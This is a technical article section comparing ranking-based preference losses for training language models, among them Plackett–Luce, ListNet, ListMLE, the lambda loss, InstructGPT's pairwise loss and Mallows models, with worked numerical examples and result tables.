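Wu and colleagues conclude that the correction makes longer lists more reliable. Their results support this, but most of the improvement over uncorrected pairs also appears with corrected pairs. A developer would also have to tune ρ for each model, since a smaller correction of 0.02 was best for the 0.6B model but left the 8B model with lists of four at 65.2%, slightly worse than no correction.

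### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The robust loss allows for mistakes in the observed ranking, but it keeps the Plackett–Luce formula, which makes the strong assumption that the odds of choosing A over B are w(A)/w(B), whatever other responses are available. In the example, A is twice as likely as B to come first when C is on the list (4/7 against 2/7) and when it isn't (4/6 against 2/6). Luce formulated this property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), as an axiom of choice in 1959. Any choice probabilities that satisfy the axiom, and are never zero, come from some set of weights. A larger or better-trained reward model can't avoid the assumption as long as each response's score depends only on the prompt and that response.

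Near-duplicate responses violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which Plackett–Luce assumes. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives an example with the three messages "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose half the judges prefer "dog" to "cat" and half prefer "cat" to "dog", so the two have equal weights. Then add "feline", which the judges consider equivalent to "cat" and which therefore gets the same weight. The judges who prefer "dog" still rank it first, so it should come first half the time, but the model predicts only a third. Doubling the weight of "dog" would fix this, but the model would then predict that "dog" beats "cat" two thirds of the time in a direct comparison, so no set of weights fits both the three-way ranking and the direct comparison.

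Fitting the model to such rankings also changes the scores. Suppose half the judges rank "dog" first, the other half rank it last, and everyone orders "cat" and "feline" at random. The best-fitting Plackett–Luce model gives "dog" a weight of 0.78, relative to 1 for each of the others. It predicts that "dog" beats "cat" 44% of the time and comes first 28% of the time, when both figures should be 50%. It also puts "dog" in the middle 32% of the time, although no judge ranks it there.

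DPO would magnify this error. With β = 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, a weight ratio of 0.78 corresponds to a probability ratio of 0.78^10, or about one twelfth. If the reference model was equally likely to write "dog" and "cat", a policy that fitted these weights exactly would write "cat" about twelve times as often. The judges are evenly split between the two words, so the difference comes only from the synonym in the training lists.

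Describing the model in terms of random noise shows where the assumption fails. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* explains that adding an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to each score and sorting the results produces Plackett–Luce rankings. The noise represents whatever makes one judgment differ from the next, such as a judge's taste for cats. A judge who likes "cat" more than average will also like "feline" more than average, so the two should share most of their noise, but the model draws it separately for each.

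Related problems affect reward models trained on pairs. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) calls a training method robust to approximate clones if adding near-copies of existing responses barely changes the learned reward function. The review *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that standard Bradley–Terry reward learning lacks this robustness, and that a modified loss provides it if preferences between responses change smoothly as the responses change.

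In a synthetic experiment in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), RLHF on data about two options gave almost all the probability to the one the majority preferred. Adding a third option to the data shifted almost all the probability to the other original option. Here IIA means that adding an option shouldn't change which of the others wins, a broader requirement than Luce's condition on odds. A Plackett–Luce model with fixed weights keeps the odds between two options the same, whatever other options are available. But training on a different set of options can change the weights, as it did for "dog".

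*RLHF and IIA* states that human preferences over text don't satisfy the assumption, but it argues this from the synonym example rather than from measurements. The APA election gives some idea of how large a violation can be in human rankings. Under the Plackett–Luce model, Kiesler's lead over Bevan in first places (1,609 to 1,053) implies that about 60% of voters should have ranked Kiesler above Bevan, but only about 50% did. However, the candidates belonged to political camps, and the responses to a prompt may not divide judges in the same way.

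AI judges may also violate IIA. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested language models' choices against six axioms of rational choice and found that the models violated IIA most. However, they were choosing from menus of economic options, not ranking text. The two models with the largest violations were also severely biased towards particular menu positions, so some of the effect may come from the order of the options rather than their similarity.

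The error is likely to be largest when a list contains several versions of the same answer and judges disagree about that answer. Lists can easily contain such repeats. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that language models naturally produce paraphrases and small stylistic variants, and developers often sample all the responses in a list from one model. A model asked for nine opinions on a contested question might give one opinion six times in different words.

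Similar responses do much less harm when judges agree on their order. The captions that Blume and colleagues ranked were nearly identical by design, but each had one more error than the last, so only one order was correct. A Plackett–Luce model can give that order a probability close to 1 by spacing the weights far enough apart.

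## ListNet: keeping only the top positions

Computing the probability of one observed ranking takes little computation under the Plackett–Luce model. But when the training target is a distribution over all the rankings, the loss has to compare two distributions across all n! rankings. Researchers working on search engines faced this problem long before anyone trained language models on ranked responses. *Learning to Rank* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2007) proposed ListNet, which avoids the problem by keeping only the top positions of each ranking.

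### Comparing two distributions over rankings

A search engine scores the documents that match a query and sorts them by score. Earlier methods learned the scores from pairs of documents. Cao and colleagues objected that ranking means predicting the order of a whole list, so ListNet trains on whole lists.

Each training query comes with documents whose relevance people have already judged. ListNet converts these judgments into target scores, while a neural network produces predicted scores for the same documents. Each set of scores defines a Plackett–Luce distribution over the n! rankings, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

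L = −Σ P_target(ranking) · log P_model(ranking)

The sum needs a term for every ranking that has a positive probability under the target. All rankings do under a Plackett–Luce target, so ten documents require 3,628,800 terms for each query at each training step.

### Grouping rankings by their first k positions

We can shorten the sum by grouping all the rankings that start with the same k documents in the same order, and comparing the probabilities of groups instead of individual rankings. Each group contains (n − k)! rankings, so there are n!/(n − k)! groups.

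For most models, finding a group's probability requires adding up the probabilities of its members. Under the Plackett–Luce model, we multiply only the first k fractions, because once the top k are fixed, the probabilities of all possible orderings of the remaining responses add up to 1. With the weights 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier example, the group of rankings that start with A has probability 4/7, which equals the sum of the probabilities of ABC and ACB (0.381 + 0.190).

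For ten documents, the choice of k has these effects:

| Positions kept | Terms in the loss | Rankings in each group | Information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 362,880 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 90 | 40,320 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 720 | 5,040 | 9.5 |
| Full ranking | 3,628,800 | 1 | 21.8 |

The last column shows how much an observation tells us if all rankings are equally likely.

With k = 1, each group consists of the rankings with a particular document in first place. If t(j) is the target probability that document j comes first, the loss is:

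L = −Σ t(j) · log [ w(j) / (w(1) + … + w(n)) ]

This is the usual softmax cross-entropy for training classifiers, with documents in place of classes. If the target weights are 4, 2 and 1 and the network gives all three documents the same score, the loss is 1.10. It falls to 0.96 when the network's probabilities match the target's.

The conference paper defines the loss for any k, but the technical report of the same work uses only k = 1. The computation for a search engine grows quickly with k, since a list of 100 documents has 9,900 groups at k = 2 and 970,200 at k = 3. *Stochastic Top-k ListNet* (2015) extends a software library's k = 1 version to larger k by training on a random sample of the groups, and reports faster training and better models.

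In ListNet's own setting, keeping only the first position discards less information than the table suggests. The probabilities of coming first are proportional to the weights, and the weights determine the whole Plackett–Luce distribution. So a network that matches the target's first-place probabilities exactly also matches its probabilities for all n! rankings. The choice of k matters when the network can't match them all, because it affects which errors add most to the loss.

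Truncation matters much more when the target isn't a Plackett–Luce distribution. Suppose again that half of a population ranks three responses A-B-C and the other half ranks them C-B-A. Fitting the full rankings gives B a weight of 1.41, relative to 1 for each of the others, so B becomes the most likely response to come first. Training with k = 1 instead pushes B's weight towards zero, because nobody puts B first, and the model predicts that B always comes last. Both fits are wrong, since everyone puts B in the middle.

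### ListMLE: scoring only the observed ranking

*Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2008) removed the sum altogether. Its method, ListMLE, takes one correct ranking for each query and minimises its negative log-probability under the Plackett–Luce model. This loss still uses every position, and Rafailov and colleagues later used it to extend DPO to rankings.

Xia and colleagues report that ListMLE significantly outperformed ListNet. They attribute this to ListNet's loss, which can penalise correct rankings. Suppose the target probability that A beats B is 0.75. A model that also gives A a probability of 0.75 has a loss of 0.56, the lowest possible. A model that gives A a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 1.16, which is higher than the 1.11 for a model that wrongly gives B a probability of 0.75. ListMLE's loss always falls as the model assigns more probability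 to the observed order.

Whether this is a flaw in ListNet depends on what the model is for. Xia and colleagues wanted to predict the single most probable ranking, and confidence in the right order does no harm there. But if 75% of judges prefer A, a model that assigns that preference a probability of 99% has the preference distribution wrong, and ListNet correctly penalises it.

When the only data is one observed ranking, the target puts all its probability on that ranking, and the cross-entropy has only one nonzero term. If five judges rank the same responses, it has at most five. The usual records of human rankings therefore never produce the factorial sum, however long the lists are. The sum arises when a developer has a probability for every ranking, perhaps because a reward model has scored all the responses, and wants the policy to reproduce the whole distribution.

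Replacing such a target with its most probable ranking discards information about how close the responses are. For example, Liu and colleagues describe two lists that ListMLE treats identically, one with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. A developer who needs the uncertainty can draw a new ranking from the target at each training step. The ListMLE loss then equals the full cross-entropy on average, though the sampling adds some noise.

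*Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models*, presented at a 2026 conference, applies ListMLE's loss to image generators by combining users' feedback on images for the same caption into one ranking. It reports better results than training with DPO on pairs.

### ListNet's loss on language models

Liu and colleagues compared both losses on language models in 2024. Their LiPO framework treats the prompt as the query and the responses as documents, and takes the scores from the policy, as DPO does. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on lists of eight responses, for Reddit post summarisation and helpful dialogue. The table gives the percentage of its outputs that each of two judges preferred to the reference texts. The first judge is the model that labelled the training lists, and the second is Google's PaLM 2.

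| Loss | Summaries, labelling model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, labelling model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListNet, k = 1 | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
| ListMLE | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| DPO on all pairs | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| Lambda loss | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

ListNet's loss did far worse than the others. Liu and colleagues explain that it works best when only a few items in a list are relevant, as with clicks on search results, whereas the responses sampled from a language model are all plausible.

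The way they built the target probably contributed to these results. They divided each response's average win probability by the list's total. If a response's comparison with itself counts as one half, the eight averages always add up to 4. Even when the labelling model is certain of the complete order, the best response gets a target probability of only 23%, and the second-best gets 20%. A policy that matches this target prefers the best response to the second-best 54% of the time, and the loss penalises any greater confidence, as Xia and colleagues had warned. The results are therefore weak evidence against truncation itself, and a target that put more probability on the best response might have done better.

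The lambda loss, which Liu and colleagues recommend, keeps all the pairs but weights them unequally. It multiplies each pair's DPO loss by how much swapping the two responses would change discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a measure of ranking quality. DCG multiplies each response's gain, which is based on its label, by a discount based on its position, 1/log2(position + 1). With eight responses, the discount falls from 1 in first place to 0.32 in eighth. For the same difference in gain, swapping first and second place changes DCG about 21 times as much as swapping seventh and eighth. The lower positions still affect training, but much less than the top ones, and the loss uses only 28 pairs instead of the 40,320 possible rankings.

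Human raters who compared three summaries at a time chose the one from the lambda-loss model 40% of the time, compared with 19% for DPO on all pairs and 16% for ListMLE. The difference was smaller for dialogue, where they chose the lambda-loss model's response 27% of the time and each of the others 20%. On a third data set, with three human-ranked responses per prompt, PaLM 2 also favoured the lambda loss, but its lead over DPO was only two or three of the 155 test prompts.

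### One preferred response against several others

Some data sets identify the best response and leave the rest unranked. The probability of that observation is just the first fraction in the Plackett–Luce product, so training on it is equivalent to using ListNet's k = 1 loss with all the target probability on the best response.

*STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss to teach models to follow instructions that contain many constraints. A language model writes one response to the full instruction and one to each of three altered versions. The first version omits half of the subjective constraints (such as "in an encouraging tone"), the second omits all of them, and the third reverses their meaning. The data set has about 31,000 instructions with an average of 7.8 constraints each. A second training stage uses reinforcement learning for constraints that a program can check.

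Hong and colleagues trained the same models with one rejected response and with three to measure what the extra responses add. The table shows results after the first stage only, as the percentage of prompts in two benchmarks, IFEval and the harder IFBench, for which a model satisfied every constraint under strict checking.

| Starting model | IFEval, one rejected | IFEval, three rejected | IFBench, one rejected | IFBench, three rejected |
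|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.3 | 79.4 | 34.0 | 38.4 |
| Tulu3-8B | 76.5 | 80.1 | 31.6 | 35.0 |

After both stages, the gains shrink to between 2.0 and 2.9 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, although every measure that Hong and colleagues report moved in the same direction. The models trained with three rejected responses also saw more text per instruction, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the extra data.

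Their construction also suggests an order for the rejected responses, since omitting half the constraints is a smaller fault than reversing all of them. The loss doesn't use this order and can work against it. In the earlier example, with weights 4, 2 and 1 and the ranking ABC, a gradient step on the full ranking raised B's score by 0.05 and lowered C's by 0.48. A step on only the first position lowers B's score by 0.29 and C's by 0.14. The second-best response's score falls twice as much as the worst one's because the model currently gives it twice the weight.

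### Permutative Preference Alignment

*Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2025) raises a similar objection to losses that treat good responses as negative examples. Its method, PPA, trains the policy directly on normalised DCG (NDCG), which is DCG divided by its highest possible value for the list. Like the lambda loss, PPA emphasises the top of the ranking, which Xia, Liu and Li consider much more important than the rest in practical uses like search.

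Suppose the labels of A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0. With the standard gain of 2^label − 1, the order ABC has an NDCG of 1. Swapping the bottom two responses lowers it to 0.96, and swapping the top two lowers it to 0.83.

NDCG depends on the scores only through the order they produce. A small change in a score usually leaves the order unchanged, so the gradient is zero and training can't proceed. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation to sorting. We can write any ranking of n responses as an n × n table with a 1 where a response takes a position and 0 everywhere else. The approximation fills the table with fractions that change gradually with the scores, then rescales it so every row and column adds up to 1. For eight responses, the table has 64 entries. PPA avoids the factorial growth without dropping any positions, but it doesn't assign probabilities to rankings, so it can't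 represent disagreement among judges. *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024) also trains on a differentiable version of NDCG.

Zhao and colleagues collected nine responses per prompt from existing sources and scored them with a reward model. They kept the two best, the two worst and four of the other five. The table shows, for four evaluations, how often a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with preference training beat the same model without it. The scoring model in the second column also labelled the training data.

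| Loss | Pair-preference model | Scoring model | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 60.8 | 56.9 | 58.0 | 52.8 |
| DPO, all pairs | 63.8 | 60.5 | 57.2 | 53.1 |
| ListMLE | 63.0 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 53.1 |
| PPA, all eight positions | 64.3 | 61.4 | 61.6 | 53.4 |
| PPA, top four positions | 61.9 | 59.4 | – | – |

PPA's clearest lead over these methods is on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to 805 questions. With Llama3.1-8B, PPA scored 61.3, compared with 59.6 for DPO on all pairs and 59.8 for ListMLE. But SLiC, a pairwise loss that stops once the preferred response leads by a fixed margin, reached 61.0. Several other methods beat PPA on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions. Human raters preferred PPA's responses to DPO's 55% of the time and to those of LiPO's method 54% of the time, but they judged only 300 pairs across three comparisons, too few to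 distinguish either figure from an even split.

The last row of the table shows the effect of truncation. The model was still trained on eight responses per prompt, but the loss counted only the first four positions, and win rates fell by about two points. In the 2024 version of the paper, *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, which used a different β, the drops were 2.6 and 1.5 points. The number of positions counted, k, seems to matter more than list length. Training on the top four of eight worked about as well as training on lists of four, so doubling the list gained almost nothing until the loss counted all eight positions. Zhao and colleagues conclude instead that list length matters more than k.

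## InstructGPT: replacing a ranking with its pairs

To train the reward model for InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI broke each ranking into pairs and trained on them with the Bradley–Terry loss. This kept every position in the ranking, whereas truncation drops the lower ones.

### All of a prompt's pairs in one update

A ranking of n responses fixes the order of n(n − 1)/2 pairs. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairs. The 33,000 training prompts must have produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million. The loss for one prompt is the average over its pairs:

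loss = −(1 / (n(n − 1)/2)) · Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Because the loss is averaged over each prompt's pairs, a prompt with nine ranked responses counts as much as a prompt with four, although it has six times as many pairs. For the ranking ABC and the weights 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier example, the pairs AB, AC and BC have losses of 0.41, 0.22 and 0.41, and the average is 0.34.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that when OpenAI shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one data set, a single pass made the reward model overfit, meaning that it learned the training comparisons at the expense of new ones. The pairs from one ranking are highly correlated, and each response in a ranking of n appears in n − 1 of them. A response from a list of nine could therefore contribute to eight separate updates in one pass, and this reward model tended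 to overfit when trained on the same data repeatedly.

OpenAI solved this by treating all the pairs from a prompt as a single batch element, so that they contribute to the same update. The overfitting stopped, and the model predicted held-out comparisons much better. In a cross-validation test, OpenAI split its labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by labellers in the remaining group. The first figure is close to how often the labellers agreed with each other, which was 72.6% of the time.

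Keeping the pairs together also saves computation. A response's score doesn't depend on what it is compared with, so the reward model needs to process each response only once. Nine responses take nine forward passes, followed by 36 subtractions. If the 36 pairs were scattered across the data set, each would need two passes, making 72. (OpenAI's paper gives the alternative as 36, apparently counting one pass per pair.)

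### Thirty-six outcomes from one ranking

Adding the losses of the pairs is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities, which would be correct if the labeller had judged every pair independently. But a labeller who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C, so the pairs are not independent.

With the weights 4, 2 and 1, the pair probabilities for the ranking ABC multiply to 2/3 × 4/5 × 2/3 = 0.356, while the Plackett–Luce model gives this ranking 0.381. The products for all six rankings add up to only 0.82. The other 0.18 goes to two circular results that no ranking can produce, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. Nine responses form 36 pairs, and if the outcomes are independent, they can combine in about 69 billion ways, of which only 362,880 are rankings. A ranking of nine responses carries at most 18.5 bits of information, compared with 36 bits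 for 36 fair yes-or-no outcomes.

Statisticians call a product like this a composite likelihood. *Weighted composite likelihood for linear mixed models in complex samples* (2023) credits the idea to Lindsay in 1988 and defines it as a product of terms, each of which is a likelihood, that need not be independent. The pairs meet this definition under the Plackett–Luce model because its pair probabilities are exactly those of Bradley–Terry.

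Maximising a composite likelihood can recover the true scores even though the pairs are not independent. At the true scores, the slope of each pair's log-likelihood averages zero over many rankings. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the terms depend on each other, so the slope of the summed log-likelihood also averages zero there.

*A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (Han and Xu, 2023) shows that, for full rankings, fitting the pairs amounts to matching each item's expected position to its observed position. In the example, the model expects A at position 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 = 1.53, counting one place for A itself and adding the chances that B and C rank above it. The judge put A first, so the unaveraged loss pushes A's score up with a slope of 0.53. The model expects B at position 2, where the judge put it, so B's score doesn't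 change.

If many judges rank the same items, the scores fitted to the pairs depend only on the items' average positions. In the APA election, fitting all the pairs would favour Bevan, the Borda winner, while fitting only the first places would favour Kiesler, the plurality winner.

### Which pairs to keep

An estimate is consistent if it approaches the true value as the amount of data grows. Han and Xu prove that using all the pairs gives consistent scores under the Plackett–Luce model, provided that the true scores and list lengths are bounded and the lists overlap enough to connect all the items. Using only some of the pairs may or may not work. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, identified a general class of consistent and inconsistent ways to split a ranking. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient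 Rank Aggregation*, state the condition as a rule about positions. If we compare the response in some position with any response below it, we must compare it with every response below it. For a ranking of nine responses, the rule gives these results:

| Pairs kept | Number of pairs | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 36 | Yes |
| Each of the top three against everything below it | 21 | Yes |
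| The best against each of the others | 8 | Yes |
| Each response against the next one down | 8 | No |
| The best against the worst | 1 | No |

The rule follows from the independence of irrelevant alternatives. At each choice, the odds of choosing A over B are w(A)/w(B), and comparing the chosen response with every response left on the list preserves these odds. If we compare the chosen response only with the response ranked next, the judge's later choices affect which pairs we keep, and those choices also depend on the weights.

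For example, take the weights 4, 2 and 1 again and keep only adjacent pairs. A comes immediately above B in the rankings ABC and CAB, which have a total probability of 0.476. B comes immediately above A in BAC and CBA, with a total of 0.276. Among the pairs we keep, A therefore beats B 63% of the time instead of 67%. The same calculation for the other pairs, and for keeping only the best and worst, gives:

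| Outcome | True probability | Adjacent pairs only | Best and worst only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.769 |
| B beats C | 0.667 | 0.648 | 0.706 |
| A beats C | 0.800 | 0.733 | 0.889 |

Collecting more rankings does not remove these errors. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the adjacent pairs approaches weights of about 2.9, 1.8 and 1, which understate the differences between the responses. A model fitted to the best and worst responses approaches 8, 2.4 and 1, which overstate the differences.

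Using every available pair can also fail when judges give only partial rankings. If a judge names only the worst of the three responses, we learn that the other two beat it. C is the worst 61% of the time and A 10% of the time, so A wins 85% of the recorded comparisons with C, rather than 80%.

InstructGPT's loss weights all pairs equally. The top response of nine is compared with eight responses below it and the eighth with only one, so the judge's first choice has eight times the weight of the last. Khetan and Oh recommend dividing each comparison's weight by the number of responses below the chosen one, which gives every choice the same total weight. They simulated Plackett–Luce judges who each ranked the top items from a set of 128. Pairs weighted this way gave the same accuracy as the full likelihood, and equally weighted pairs did worse.

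Equal weights, unlike position-based weights, don't rely on the Plackett–Luce model. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, studied models that add random noise to each score and sort the results. When the noise has a symmetric distribution, such as a Gaussian, they recommend using all pairs with equal weight. OpenAI's choice of pairs is therefore consistent under both Plackett–Luce and these symmetric-noise models.

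### Pairs against whole rankings

Scoring a whole ranking under the Plackett–Luce model already takes little computation, so splitting it into pairs doesn't avoid any factorial computation. Khetan and Oh point out that splitting offers no computational gain for data like this.

Splitting does avoid a large computation in other cases. Suppose a judge reports which response came tenth, which nine were above it and which were below, without ordering either group. The exact probability of this report is a sum over the 9! = 362,880 orders of the top group. Khetan and Oh replace this sum with comparisons between the tenth response and those below it. They estimate that for position p, this reduces computation by a factor of (p − 1)! but increases the squared error by a factor of about p, ignoring logarithmic terms. With Gaussian noise, even the probability of a full ranking has no closed formula,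 but the probability of one pair is still easy to compute.

Han and Xu's formula for the variance of scores fitted to full rankings has a term for every possible ranking, and the number of rankings grows factorially with the number of items. They had data on races with up to 14 horses, which can finish in about 87 billion orders, so they didn't use the full likelihood for that data, even though the fitting itself would have been fast.

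When both methods are computationally feasible, the choice between them depends on how much information the pairs lose. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* compares them for a simplified reward model, which scores responses as a weighted sum of d fixed features and learns only the weights. The paper proves that both methods approach the true reward, with an error that shrinks like √(d/m) for m rankings. The bound for whole rankings also grows with the square of the list length, but the paper attributes this to a loose proof. With enough data, the whole-ranking estimate has the smaller variance.

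This agrees with *Fast construction of optimal composite likelihoods* (2021), which explains that a composite likelihood matches the information in the full likelihood only in special cases. A list of two responses is one such case, because its only pair is the full ranking. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, call pairwise methods "inherently less efficient" for the same reason.

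We can work out the size of the loss if all n responses have equal weights and the Plackett–Luce model is correct. The variance of an estimated score, for a given number of rankings, is then proportional to these quantities:

whole rankings: (n − 1) / (n − H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

all pairs: 4(n + 1) / (3n)

The table converts them into the number of independent comparisons, spread evenly over the same responses, that would give the same precision as one ranking.

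| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth when split into pairs | Worth when scored whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| 20 | 190 | 27.1 | 32.8 |

Splitting a ranking of nine responses into its 36 pairs gives about as much information as 11 independent comparisons. Treating the pairs as independent when calculating error bars would make the variance 3.3 times too small. Most of this gap comes from the ranking rather than the splitting, because even using the full likelihood gives only as much information as 12.3 comparisons. To match the full likelihood's precision, developers using pairs would need about 14% more rankings of nine, or about 6% more rankings of four. The extra percentage needed grows with list length but never exceeds a third. These figures would change if some responses were much better than others.

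A more precise reward estimate doesn't guarantee a better policy. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* gives an example with four responses in which always choosing the response with the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons there are. Lowering the estimates for responses that are rare in the data solves the problem. This matters for both pairs and whole rankings.

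The advantage of whole rankings also depends on the Plackett–Luce model being right. In the earlier example of "dog", "cat" and "feline", fitting the full rankings gave "dog" only a 44% chance of beating "cat". Fitting all the pairs equally gives the three words the same weight, so the model correctly predicts 50%. The distribution over rankings is still wrong, because the model predicts that "dog" comes first a third of the time instead of half. But the pair probabilities are right in this case, and those are what a Bradley–Terry reward model is supposed to predict.

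Khetan and Oh's weights can make this kind of error worse. In one example, half the judges rank A-B-C and the other half rank C-B-A. Equally weighted pairs give B the same weight as A and C, the full likelihood gives it 1.41 times as much, and the position-based weights give it twice as much.

### Keeping only the best and the worst

Many developers don't use all the pairs. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) reports that in many academic studies, researchers score several responses to each prompt with a reward model and keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. This produces an ordinary DPO data set, with one preferred and one rejected response per prompt, so the policy processes two responses per prompt during training instead of the whole list.

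Keeping only the best and worst of nine scored responses discards the other seven responses and 35 of the 36 pairs. There are 72 possible choices of best and worst, so this selection keeps at most 6.2 of the 18.5 bits needed to specify a full ranking. Each choice is consistent with 5,040 different rankings. The selection also discards the scores, which showed how close the responses were.

The remaining pair, though, is more reliable than a typical one. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the response a judge ranks best has a higher true weight than the one ranked worst in 80% of rankings, while a random pair from the ranking is in the right order 71% of the time. This helps a developer who only wants to know which responses are better.

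Training on only the best and worst responses is less useful for learning how much better one response is than another. In the calculation above, it gives A eight times the weight of C instead of four. With β = 0.1, DPO turns that doubling into an extra factor of 2^10, or about 1,000, in how strongly the policy favours A over C relative to the reference model. Training on a random pair from each ranking would take the same compute and give the right weights with enough rankings, though with more noise.

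That comparison applies to judges whose rankings vary. A fixed reward model always puts the same responses in the same order, so only its discarded scores, and no selection of its pairs, could show how close two responses are.

In Zhao and colleagues' results for a small model, given earlier, DPO on all pairs beat DPO on only the best and worst responses in three of four evaluations, which suggests that the discarded pairs have some practical value. However, Haldar and colleagues describe training on rankings as underexplored in practice.

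## RCPO: probabilities based on distance from a central ranking

The losses in the last three sections start from a score for each response. The Mallows model, which Colin Mallows published in 1957, instead starts from one central ranking. A single number controls how fast the probability of other rankings falls with their distance from it. Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), which Tang and Feng presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, trains language models with a variant of the Mallows model. How hard a Mallows model is to compute with depends mostly on how it measures distance.

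### The normalising constant

Let d be the distance between a ranking and the central ranking, and let θ be a dispersion between 0 and 1. Then:

P(ranking) = θ^d / Z, where Z is the sum of θ^d over all n! rankings

With θ near 0, almost every judge gives the central ranking. With θ = 1, all rankings are equally likely.

The original model uses the Kendall distance, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in different orders. Suppose the central ranking is ABC and θ is 0.5. ABC itself is at distance 0, ACB and BAC are at distance 1, BCA and CAB are at distance 2, and CBA is at distance 3. Adding up the six terms gives:

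Z = 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 + 0.125 = 2.625

For the Kendall distance there is a much shorter route. Build a ranking by inserting the responses one at a time, in their central order. A goes in first. B can go below A, which creates no disagreement with the central ranking, or above it, which creates one. These two options contribute a factor of 1 + θ. C can then go at the bottom, in the middle or at the top, creating zero, one or two disagreements, whatever the order of A and B. This contributes 1 + θ + θ². Every ranking comes from exactly one series of insertions, and its distance is the total number of disagreements they created, so multiplying out the factors gives the whole sum:

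Z = (1 + θ)(1 + θ + θ²) … (1 + θ + … + θ^(n−1))

For three responses, this is 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625, as before. For nine responses, we multiply eight short factors instead of adding 362,880 terms, and get about 148. The central ranking then has a probability of about 1/148, or 0.7%, which is about 2,450 times its probability if all rankings were equally likely.

Meilă describes a similar construction that fills the places from the top. At each place, the judge goes down the remaining items in the order of the central ranking, skipping zero or more before taking one. Each skip lowers the ranking's probability by a factor of θ. The factor for each place is independent of the others, so each place can have its own θ. This gives the generalised Mallows model, in which judges can agree closely about the best items and much less about the rest.

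### Spearman's footrule

Another common distance, Spearman's footrule, adds up how many places each item has moved. ACB and BAC are at distance 2 from ABC, and the other three are at distance 4. With θ = 0.5, the constant is 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625 = 1.6875.

The insertion argument fails here. Inserting a response pushes down everything below it, and the effect on the distance depends on where those responses already were. Alimohammadi and Asgari (2025), in *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, write the constant as the permanent of a matrix. The matrix has a row for each response and a column for each position, and each entry is θ raised to the number of places moved:

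| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each ranking corresponds to a choice of one entry from each row and each column, and the product of these entries is θ^d. The permanent is the sum of these products over all n! rankings. It is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs, and nobody knows a fast way to compute it exactly for general matrices.

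The literature disagrees about how hard the footrule constant is to compute. *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* calls the problem NP-hard, which would mean that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Alimohammadi and Asgari say much the same. But Bärtschi, Geissmann and colleagues (2016), in *On computing the total displacement number via weighted Motzkin paths*, had already given an algorithm that counts the rankings at any footrule distance d in about n⁴ steps. There are only about n²/4 possible distances, so multiplying each count by θ^d and adding the results gives the exact constant in polynomial time. The hardness claim therefore seems to be wrong for the footrule.

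Their algorithm relies on a correspondence that Petersen and Guay-Paquet (2014) found in *The generating function for total displacement*. Each ranking corresponds to a path of n steps that go up, down or straight ahead, starting and ending at height zero and never going below it. The area under the path is half the footrule distance. Many rankings share a path, and multiplying a weight for each step gives their number. An up or down step at height h has weight h, and a flat step has weight 2h + 1. Three responses have four paths:

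| Path | Area | Footrule distance | Rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| flat, flat, flat | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| up, down, flat | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| flat, up, down | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| up, flat, down | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The weights depend only on the current height, so a program can compute the counts step by step without listing the paths. Bärtschi and colleagues report that their code runs quickly for up to 100 items.

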